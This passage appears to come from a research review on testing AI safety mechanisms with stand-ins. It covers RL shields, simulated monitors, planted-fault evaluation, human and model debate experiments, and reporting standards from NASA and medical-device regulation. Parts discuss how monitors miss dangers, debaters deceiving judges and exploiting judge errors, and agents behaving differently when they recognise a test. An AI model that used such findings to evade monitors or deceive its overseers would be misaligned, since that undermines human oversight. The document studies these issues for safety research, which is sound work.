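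The benefit of shielding depended on the grid's layout. In grids where the straight path ran past pits, shielding made no difference in the three smallest versions. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In grids with slippery shortcuts, shielding made almost no difference, perhaps because the pits were further from the best paths.

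This method needs accidents instead of a correct model. Agents consistently fell into pits early in training, and the algorithm learned from those falls. During training, Tappler and colleagues had the shield treat untried actions as harmless, since the agent would otherwise never explore. They propose that the final shield treat such actions as harmful.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce accidents during learning. They assume that the designer knows which events can follow each action but not how likely they are. Their shield is cautious at first and is recomputed as estimates of these probabilities improve. They compared it with an oracle shield computed from the true probabilities, in five environments with 100 repetitions each. In most environments, the two shields led to about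 the same number of safety violations during training.

The comparison with an oracle is valuable because it measures how much worse the learning shield does without the true model. But in 5% of steps, the agent bypassed the shield and chose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, because it might otherwise never have discovered that some of them were safe. This is harmless in a simulator but might be unacceptable on a real aircraft.

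The results also depended on the shield's lookahead, the number of future steps it takes into account. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 or more, it never did. A better model would probably not have helped the shields with shorter lookaheads. In another environment, increasing the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

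The shield's threshold was 5%, but with the standard settings, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe in a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision. The shield usually found no action that met the threshold, so it fell back on the safest ones available. Readers would not learn this from a paper that reported only the threshold.

### Point estimates and robust shields

A learned probability is only an estimate. Suppose the designer of the robot's shield estimates the slip probability by having the robot leave a slippery tile ten times. If the true value is 0.10, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the robot never slips. The estimate is then zero, and a shield computed from it would treat the edge of the pit as perfectly safe.

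*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence, and computes the shield for the worst case within it. After ten attempts without a slip, a 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.31, so the shield would block the slippery tiles. The robot would need 72 attempts without a slip to bring the upper end down to 0.05. A real shield needs more data, because its intervals must all contain their true probabilities at once, with the same confidence.

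The experiments compared four shields: one with the true probabilities, one with single estimates, and two with intervals. They used two versions each of a grid with bombs, a media-streaming task and a game based on Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state and an overall confidence of 95%.

With small and moderate samples, the shield based on single estimates often failed to meet the required safety level, even though its agents often earned high rewards. The interval-based shields met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. With little data, they were so cautious that rewards fell, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield at all. With more data, their results approached those of the shield given the true probabilities.

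This is direct evidence that a shield tested with a perfect model can be much safer than the same kind of shield built from data. It also shows that the problem can be solved, though doing so takes more data and reduces performance. But the solution depends on several assumptions. The researchers used a simulator in which they could try any action in any state as often as they liked, including the dangerous ones. They also had to know either which events were possible or the lowest probability that any possible event could have. Without knowing one of these, no number of samples can rule out an event that has never occurred.

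The designer also has to choose what the model leaves out. In the Pac-Man game, the shield's model tracks the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost but ignores the coins, which reduces it to 4,624 states. Ignoring the coins is clearly safe in a game whose rules are known. For a programming agent, it is much harder to say which parts of a computer system have no effect on safety.

### Shields for agents that see imperfectly

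A shield also needs the system's current state as an input. Scarbro and colleagues studied a system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network uses a camera image to choose among 15 combinations of heading and distance from the line. If it chooses the wrong one, an ordinary shield will permit actions that are safe in the estimated state but not in the actual one.

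Their solution uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single guess into a set of plausible answers. The researchers run the network on calibration images whose true positions they know, and measure how large the sets must be to include the true position in, say, 95% of cases. In use, the network outputs a set of positions for each image, and the shield permits an action only if it would be safe at all of them.

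Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot used in place of the aircraft. They tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% on trips of up to 30 steps, and compared the results with an ordinary shield that trusted the network's single best guess. The new shield generally made the vehicle less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But higher coverage requires larger sets of positions, and the vehicle gets stuck when no action is safe in every position in the set. This happened fairly rarely at 95% coverage, where the new shield did better overall, but so often at the higher levels that the vehicle completed fewer trips than with the ordinary shield.

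The experiment ended the run when the aircraft got stuck, so it did not test the pilot takeover that would make getting stuck harmless. A pilot who suddenly has to take control on a taxiway may make mistakes too.

The method still requires a correct model of how the vehicle moves, and the 95% applies to single images. If errors were independent, the chance that all 30 sets on a trip contained the true position would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%, although most errors would not cause an accident. The calibration images must also resemble the images the vehicle sees in use. The researchers took theirs by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, while a shielded vehicle would visit some positions much more often than others. They leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work.

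The final test used another stand-in, a table of how often the network had produced each set of positions. The researchers calculated the outcomes from this table instead of running the camera and network during each trip. This method treats each image's error as independent of the others, but on a real taxiway, low sun could mislead the camera for many images in a row.

### Monitors that know the hidden objective

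Monitors usually have no guarantee, so their value depends on how often they are right. An experimenter can remove the uncertainty about a monitor's accuracy by computing each warning from the correct answer.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) does this to test whether a language model can learn unstated safety rules from warnings alone. The main experiments use five small grid worlds. In each, the agent sees one score, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wants. In one world, the agent has to get past a box. Pushing the box straight down earns 45 visible points but traps it in a corner, so the hidden score is 35. A slightly longer route earns 43 on both scores.

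In each round, the model plans three attempts. A program compares the agent's actions with the hidden objective and reports which steps were dangerous, but not why. The model then writes a short list of rules, which is all it carries into the next round.

After three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of zero warnings in all five worlds. Its rules often identified the danger correctly. For the box, the model wrote that entering the square was dangerous from the north and safe from the west.

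Gallego compared this with an agent that could revise its rules but received no warnings, and which did not find the safe route past the box. In a world where it was meant to travel clockwise around a track, its median hidden score was −10, compared with 20 for an agent that never revised its rules. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. But the prompt told this agent "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even a dangerous one, as if a monitor had checked and missed every violation. Some of the harm may have come from this false reassurance.

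#### Adding false alarms

Gallego then made the warnings less reliable. Every dangerous step still triggered one, but each harmless step also triggered one with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Gallego told the model that warnings might be wrong, but not how often. At 50%, the hidden score was on average 15% lower than with perfect warnings.

This average makes the method look more robust than it was, because most of the score comes from reaching the goal, which unsafe agents also do:

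| World | Hidden score with perfect warnings | Hidden score with many false alarms | Hidden score of the unsafe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 43 | 35 (at 10% and above) | 35 |
| Absent supervisor | 41 | 17 (at 20% and above) | 17 |

In the second world, a forbidden tile offers a shortcut, but an agent that takes it loses visible points only when a supervisor is present. In both worlds, enough false alarms lowered the score to that of the unsafe route, so the warnings no longer had any measurable benefit. In two other worlds, false alarms made no difference. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier showed that a false-alarm rate near 10% is realistic.

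In the track world, the score collapsed with 5% false alarms but recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model, while many prompt it to look for patterns. Chance could also explain this, because there were few runs and their results varied widely. In the absent-supervisor world, three runs with perfect warnings had hidden scores ranging from 17 to 41, with a median of 25, so the fall from 41 to 17 in the table could also be partly due to chance.

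#### Missed dangers

The experiment did not test a monitor that misses some dangers, which Gallego expects to be a worse problem. How much worse depends on the pattern of misses. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of dangerous actions and its misses are random. If an agent makes the same dangerous move in three attempts, the chance that it gets no warning is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A monitor that always catches four of five equally common kinds of danger, and never catches the fifth, also has an 80% catch rate, but the agent would never learn about the fifth kind.

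Gallego also addresses the objection that a designer who can build a monitor that recognises every danger could simply write down the rules. Gallego replies that recognising a danger is often easier than explaining it. For example, a reviewer may see that a box is stuck without being able to say which approach caused it. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because the dangers were recognised by a program with access to the hidden objective. In the absent-supervisor world, that program continues to monitor the agent even when the supervisor is absent.

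### Planted faults

Researchers can plant errors to measure the catch rate of a monitor or a human reviewer. They might add a bug to a working program or a harmful command to an ordinary session. Only the experimenter knows the right answer, so the test measures the monitor's own ability.

An early example with language models is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which trained a model to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI tested the critic on inserted bugs and, because these may differ from the bugs a model produces, also on naturally occurring ones that earlier reviewers had noticed. But the second set contained only bugs that someone had already found, so a good score on it does not show how well the critic finds bugs that people overlook.

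Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many natural ones remain, which software engineers call error seeding:

estimated natural faults = natural faults found ÷ catch rate for planted faults

Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%, and also catches 20 natural ones. The formula gives 25 natural faults, so five remain. This assumes that natural faults are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the monitor catches only 40% of natural faults, there are 50 and 30 remain.

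Natural faults also make the false-alarm rate harder to measure. If a monitor flags a real bug in a line that the researchers did not change, they may count it as a false alarm. Someone has to check such cases by hand, or the monitor will look worse than it is.

### Error rates in the laboratory and in use

Comparing a monitor's results on staged and real actions is the best check on a laboratory test. Anthropic's classifier in Claude Code caught 89% of the staged commands from the study with paid testers and 83% of the 52 real cases. With so few real cases, the second figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true rates may be the same. Anthropic may also have changed the classifier between the tests.

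The real cases are not a random sample either, because somebody had to discover them before Anthropic could use them. Harmful commands that nobody noticed are missing, and a classifier may be more likely to miss those too. False alarms are easier to count once the classifier is in use, since a blocked command usually interrupts someone's work.

Developers could look for harmful commands that the monitor missed by checking a random sample of unflagged commands. This is slow when harm is rare. If one command in a thousand is harmful and the monitor catches 83% of them, a reviewer would have to read almost 6,000 unflagged commands, on average, to find a harmful one. Checking only the unflagged commands that the monitor rated most suspicious would be faster, but it would overlook kinds of harm that the monitor does not detect at all.

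## People playing the part of the AI

Some safety methods are proposed for AI systems more capable than any that exist at the time. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested testing such methods early by having people play the part of the AI. They describe this as a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique in which people openly stand in for the machine. They reasoned that a method that relies on human judgement can fail because people judge badly, however good the machines become. Since people would not change as the algorithms did, lessons about human judges would keep some of their value.

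### How debate is supposed to work

Their main example is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy.

Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. If the first has no further objection, Bali wins. The judge has checked one point about passports instead of comparing every destination.

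Language models could not debate each other before a judge in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using two human debaters and a human judge to find out whether the winning strategy is honest. The experimenter must know the right answer to each question without the judge knowing it. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the judge needs some facts to check. The debaters should also give no "tells", signs of lying that people show but machines would not.

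When people play a dishonest AI, it is hard to remove the tells that show they are lying. In one informal game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge could see only a single pixel chosen by each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easier for someone describing a real picture than for someone inventing one. Because this test relies on the limits of human liars, a win obtained this way is very little evidence about machines.

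Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson present misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed the mistake, and the layperson believed the liar. In a later debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition splits a hard question among people who each see only a small part of it. They play the part of AI systems that would one day do the same work in far greater numbers. The AI safety organisation Ought (2018) built a web application called Mosaic for these experiments.

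Ought (2020) then tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported it with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine those claims. Each judge saw one step, such as a smaller claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The expert's original claim counted as true only if every step passed.

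The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55% when judges had no argument to read, 65% when they saw quotations for the main claim, and 69% when the argument also had smaller claims. However, Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. Three other rules for the longer arguments gave 67%, 59% and 55%, and calling every claim false would have scored 51%.

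Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and a whole argument fails if one step is rejected. If each sound step had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, an argument with four steps would pass 66% of the time and one with 20 steps only 12%. The method is meant for long arguments, so it would need much more reliable judges.

Some errors came from splitting the text up. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and no short quotation could show that they were adults, though the whole review made this clear. An AI system restricted to short quotations would have the same problem, so this finding depends less than most on the fact that people played the parts.

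### Human debaters and short stories

The best-known debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has read little or none of it.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for right and wrong answers and picked supporting passages. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to read the story and any passages or arguments their condition provided. On questions where the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best decoy, accuracy rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% with the selected passages, but adding the arguments brought no further gain (71.7%).

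*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments to test whether the arguments had failed because nobody answered them. The 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgement. When they had little incentive to abstain, they answered 72.2% of questions correctly with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

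Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a positive result with a different design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, who included 12 members of a university debating team and six of the researchers, served as both debaters and judges. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, for a small score penalty.

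The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and the judge has to decide whether it is. Judges were correct in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Michael and colleagues then had GPT-4 play the debaters and consultants. Human judges were correct in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. The main reason was that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Human consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 was telling the truth than when it was lying, perhaps because a clumsy lie is easier to recognize than an unremarkable true answer.

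### Models as debaters and judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step kept the one a judge would probably find most persuasive. The judges could not see the story, but software marked which quotations were genuine. Some judges were language models. The others were people, 21 of whom remained after training and a test phase.

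| Study | Debaters or consultants | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% |

Without help, people were right 60% of the time and the models 48%. Debate raised both figures by 28 percentage points, while consultancy raised them by 18 points for people and only 6 for models. A researcher who used only model judges would therefore have estimated debate's lead over consultancy at 22 points, rather than the 10 points measured with people. The results from model judges put the methods in the right order but overstated the difference, much as those from simulated annotators did in AlpacaFarm.

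Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, put models in every role. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they replaced human judges with weak models and compared debate, consultancy and direct answers across many tasks. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

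Irving and Askell proposed keeping the human judge and replacing the machines with people. Kenton and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the machines and replacing the human judge with a model. Their experiment can show how a model judge would perform in an automated system, but not whether people are good enough judges, which was the original question.

### Experiments with human judges since 2025

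Newer studies have tested judges who already hold an opinion. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had both people and models judge controversial claims, and debate again did better than consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both its own study and Rahman's, models without an assigned opinion ended up more accurate than people.

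Carro and colleagues collected judgements from 507 people in five conditions. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

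The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. A group that starts at 41% and then guesses again will average 50%, so about half of the rise could be a return to chance. When other participants read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim, 58.4% were correct, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

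Model judges responded differently to the same kind of debate, so no single model could have substituted for the others, let alone for people. With no opinion assigned to them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Panels of human and AI judges also produced different results. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes, weighted by confidence, debate raised the group's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each given a true or false opinion to start from, accuracy under the same rule rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, which was not a significant change. Three copies of one model are likely to share mistakes that three different people would not.

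### Skill, task and access to the text

People wrote and judged the arguments in both Parrish's and Michael's experiments, so a difference between people and machines can't explain why only Michael's debates helped. Michael and colleagues point to three differences in design: their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, and their judges could ask questions and never saw the story.

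Later results make the first two explanations less likely. Khan and colleagues fixed debates at three rounds, and their human judges were as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they took part. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, even in single-turn debates. Access to the story is therefore the most likely explanation. A judge with 90 seconds to search the text can find evidence without relying on the debaters, and a quarter of the judges Parrish and colleagues surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

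Hiding the text also makes any help look more valuable. A judge who hasn't read the text gains from the quotations as well as the arguments, and in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, only the quotations helped. But quotations alone can't explain debate's lead over consultancy, because Michael's human consultants quoted more new text per round than the debaters did.

The choice of task matters most when models are the judges. A model can't have learned the plot of a story that wasn't in its training data, but it may well have learned about supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues suggest this is one reason their model judges, most of which started above 84%, had little to gain. They also cite Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that models trained to answer questions directly may be poorly prepared to judge debates.

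Differences in skill are easiest to see in Michael's experiment, where human judges faced both human and machine debaters. But the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 joined months after data collection began, when the group of participants had changed. Judges' accuracy was also not significantly different between debates with GPT-4 (78%) and debates with people (84%).

### Do human debaters predict machine debaters?

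The case for using people as debaters can be set out as an argument:

1. Human debaters argue about as well as the machines that will replace them.
2. They also lie about as well.
3. Judges respond to the arguments, and not to signs that only a human or only a machine would give.
4. Machines will not find effective ways to persuade that people do not use.
5. Therefore, if judges reach the truth with human debaters, they will also reach it with machines.

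The first premise was false for 2023 models. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it often repeated itself. People are not ideal debaters either, since the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong.

But a prediction can be useful even if people and models differ in skill. Michael and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with skilled people made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, and they expected better models to have the same effect. Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive their models were and found that the accuracy of model judges rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. Michael and colleagues had predicted the direction of both effects from their experiment with people, though not the accuracy of any particular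 system.

Irving and Askell worried that people would be too reluctant or too unpractised to lie well. In Michael's study the machine was worse at lying than the people were, probably because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues say the same training makes it unclear whether their results would hold for deceptive models. A university debating team may therefore provide a better test of debate against a capable liar than today's AI assistants do.

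Researchers can hide some tells. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the researchers showed the judge both speeches only after both were finished. AI models also have tells, such as GPT-4's clumsy lies, and a judge who learns to rely on these may do worse with a better model that lacks them.

The premise about persuasion is the weakest. A machine can write thousands of arguments where a person writes one, and keep whichever works best on a particular judge. It can also train on far more debates than any person will take part in. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker model judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking. Human judges have different weaknesses, and a debating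 team that practises for a few months is unlikely to find all of them.

Mathematical guarantees don't fill this gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate assign the checking to an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. A person doing the checking may make mistakes. A good result at one level of AI ability also may not hold at higher levels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell as the overseen system became stronger.

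Irving and Askell anticipated part of this objection. They hoped that relative results, such as one form of debate being reliably better than another, would carry over to advanced machines, but they did not expect exact accuracy figures to do so. With human judges, debate beat consultancy when people were the debaters, tied with it when GPT-4 debated, and beat it again with GPT-4 Turbo. The results from human debaters would therefore have been a misleading guide to GPT-4 but a good guide to the stronger GPT-4 Turbo.

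They also considered a negative result easier to trust than a positive one, and the objection about persuasion supports this. A capable machine could use any dishonest strategy that works for human debaters, and it might also find one they missed. Barnes and Christiano ran human debates for OpenAI in 2020, mostly about physics puzzles, and found that a dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say which step contains the mistake. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, where a short quotation could often settle the matter. The physics debates are more relevant to anyone planning to use debate on long technical arguments, and they give reason to worry.

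## What a paper should report about its stand-ins

Whether debate helped a judge depended on details such as how well the debaters lied and how much of the story the judge could read. Readers can weigh these details only if the paper reports them. Researchers in robotics, spaceflight and medicine often use substitutes for people and machines, and they have drawn up rules for describing those substitutes.

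### Riek's questions and a study that answered them

Riek counted how rarely robot researchers reported on their wizards, the hidden people who operate the robots, and then proposed 23 questions for any paper that uses one. Pettersson and Wik reprint the whole list, which covers the robot, the user, the wizard and the general conduct of the study.

*Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) used these guidelines to describe an experiment on suspicion. A small robot on a table called out to passers-by at a New Zealand university and offered them a leftover cookie. In half of the conditions, the robot also offered them $2 to eat the cookie. A man made the same offers to other passers-by. The money put people off. When the robot made the offer, 61% accepted the plain cookie, but only 30% accepted the cookie with the money. Making the robot autonomous would have taken too much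 time and too many resources, so the main researcher operated it from a nearby table while looking like a student at a laptop.

| Riek's questions | Answers in the cookie experiment |
|---|---|
| How many robots, and of what kind? | One small humanoid, a Nao, with two spares |
| Which parts were autonomous? | The robot thanked people by itself when they took the coin; the wizard triggered everything else |
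| What could the robot do? | Speak, move its arms and sense touch, but not walk reliably around the campus |
| What were the hypotheses about the robot and the users? | People would suspect a hidden catch in an overly generous offer, even from a robot |
| How many users took part? | 251, including those who met the man; 224 after exclusions |
| Who were they? | Passers-by, alone or in groups, 97% of them students |
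| What instructions did they get? | None, because they did not know they were in a study |
| Did the simulation convince them? | Nine people guessed that it was a study, and the researchers excluded them |
| What did they expect of the robot before and after? | No measure beforehand; participants explained their choice afterwards |
| How many wizards, and who were they? | One, the main researcher |
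| Did the wizard know the hypothesis? | Yes |
| What could the wizard make the robot do? | Start prepared actions, following a script printed in an appendix |
| What could the wizard perceive? | The view from the robot's cameras, and any conversation within earshot |
| How did the researchers handle wizard errors? | They left the participant out of the data or added a comment |
| How did the wizard train? | In a pilot study |
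| Where did it happen, and what stayed constant? | Indoors on campus; the same words and posture each time |
| What were the scenarios? | One offer, with or without $2 |
| Was it part of an iterative design process? | An earlier online version helped to set the sample size |
| Does the paper discuss the method's limitations? | It says that the wizard knew the hypotheses and lists precautions |

A sceptical reader most needs to know whether the wizard, the person operating the robot, knew the hypotheses. The script fixed what the robot said, but the wizard still chose when to start each action, and a slight hesitation could have made a strange offer seem stranger. Student volunteers explained the study to participants afterwards, and one who did not know the hypotheses could perhaps have operated the robot instead.

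Lebrun and colleagues are less helpful about errors. They list their reasons for excluding 27 people, and wizard error is not among them. But their rule allowed them to leave a participant unrecorded after a mistake, so readers can't tell how many mistakes there were.

*Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer form that would help with that, drafted by a working group of the engineering association IEEE. Researchers must report how many participants or trials they excluded for each reason, including system failures. The form also covers the reason for the sample size and links to code. It can go in an appendix, where space is less of a problem. But it has only one field for how the robot was operated, with "autonomous", "Wizard of Oz" and "hybrid" as examples, so it can't replace Riek's questions about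 the wizard.

### What changes when the overseer or the safeguard is simulated

Riek's list fits experiments with a simulated machine and a real person, but AI safety experiments often have a working agent and a simulated overseer. Pettersson and Wik note that some of the questions don't apply outside robotics, and others need a new meaning here. If a language model plays the overseer, the equivalent of the wizard's training is the prompt, the exact model version and its settings. The number of trials is also less informative than the number of users, because running a script ten times as often does not make it more like a person.

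What the stand-in can perceive matters more here than in most robot studies, because an oracle's whole advantage lies in what it knows. Pettersson and Wik describe a method that could help record this. Mavrikis and Gutierrez-Santos developed tutoring software by having a teacher play the program. In each round they narrowed the channels between teacher and pupil and the teacher's freedom to improvise, until the teacher's part was simple enough for software. A paper could likewise describe a simulated overseer's channels of communication and its freedom to improvise. For example, the coded approver in the browser test by Irshad and colleagues received the browser's risk label and could only approve or deny.

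Riek asks how the experimenters controlled for wizard error. For a safety mechanism, the error rate is often the main result, so the paper should report it as a number. The kind of error matters too. The design students who tried Jansen and Colombo's interface expected users to forgive a system that confused similar things, but to lose trust in one that mistook a carrot for a strawberry. The interface uses a table that lists one error of each kind for every correct answer. Researchers who simulate a monitor could publish a similar table, which would show whether their monitor ever missed, say, a deletion command disguised as a backup.

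Li, whose experiments Pettersson and Wik cite, found that four things affect how consistently a simulated system behaves: the rules for the interaction, the wizard's screen, the wizard's interpretation of what participants do, and a change of wizard. Researchers who block an agent's commands by hand could measure consistency by having a second person judge a random sample of those commands. If the two people agree on all 60 commands, their true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 5%.

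Whether the simulation was convincing also matters with a simulated overseer, because the agent might realise that the overseer is simulated. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently. A paper can at least report whether the agent's messages or written reasoning mentioned being tested.

### Grading a stand-in: NASA's standard

NASA engineers often have to rely on simulations of systems they can't fully test before flight. The agency developed its rules for these simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements, but none of them sets a minimum quality for a simulation. Engineers must grade the simulation and report the grades, and the people using it to make a decision judge whether the grades are good enough.

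One of the grades is for validation, which means comparing the simulation with the real system. The right-hand column below gives examples of NASA's levels for a simulated person who approves a programming agent's commands.

| Level | What NASA requires | Example for a simulated approver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | The researchers chose its error rate themselves |
| 1 | The concept fits the problem and agrees with available evidence | Its rules follow published findings on how people approve requests |
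| 2 | Key results match data from a sufficiently similar system | It matches people who approve an agent's payments |
| 3 | All key results match the real system in a representative environment | It matches programmers in a staged test |
| 4 | All results match the real system in actual use, across its full range | It matches programmers at their own work, for every kind of command |

Turan's fatigue formula would be at level 0. The overseer that Teegavarapu and colleagues built for robot arms is harder to grade, because it ranked training methods exactly as people did but was poor at predicting when they would step in. It might reach level 3 if the ranking is the only key result, but not if the timing of interventions matters too. A paper therefore has to state which results the stand-in needs to reproduce.

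NASA also requires a warning label on results from a simulation used outside its validated range. The label must state which limit was exceeded, by how much, and how this might affect the result. Results would need such a label if researchers validated a simulated customer on product returns and then used it to approve dangerous commands.

NASA's software engineering handbook quotes another useful rule from an earlier version of the standard, under which engineers had to say clearly if they had done nothing on a required point. The current version keeps this rule for uncertainty, where engineers must give a numerical estimate, a description in words, or a statement that they have neither.

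The handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026) covers simulations that consist of AI models. NASA warns that a model trained to imitate another model inherits all of the original's assumptions and limitations and adds its own. Training data can also be "too clean", which leaves a model unable to handle messy real input. A simulated user trained on conversations with other simulated users could easily have both problems.

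### Matching the evidence to the decision

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. Its central rule is that the evidence for a model should be in proportion to the risk of relying on it. That risk depends on the model's influence (how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision.

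*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, applies this rule to AI models used in developing and manufacturing drugs. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so influence is low and the risk is medium.

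The same model can need different amounts of evidence for different uses. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* considers a computer model of the metal plates surgeons use to repair ribs. The model is the only evidence for a design change in one use and supports physical tests of the new plates in the other. Similarly, a scripted approver needs far more support if it provides a company's only evidence before it lets an agent make payments than if it helps developers find faults before a trial with customers.

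NASA combines five levels of influence with five levels of consequence in a grid. Full compliance is most important when, for instance, a simulation is the only source of information and a wrong decision could have at least moderate consequences. If the consequences would be negligible, there is little pressure to comply, whatever the simulation's influence.

V&V 40 also applies to simulated people. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* uses it for the simulated patients on which engineers develop automatic devices for critical care. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* uses it for whole clinical trials run on a computer, which it divides into six submodels. It calls for evidence about each submodel and then about the complete simulation. An AI safety experiment with a simulated user, a simulated environment and an automatic grader needs evidence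 about each part and about the whole setup, because parts that are good separately can still work badly together.

If an experiment only simulated the person who approves every action, that approval is not a reason to rate the risk as low. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, guards against this mistake by rating an agent's risk before counting any human review. The rating reflects what the agent could do if its controls failed, and the human review then has to be tested as part of the workflow.

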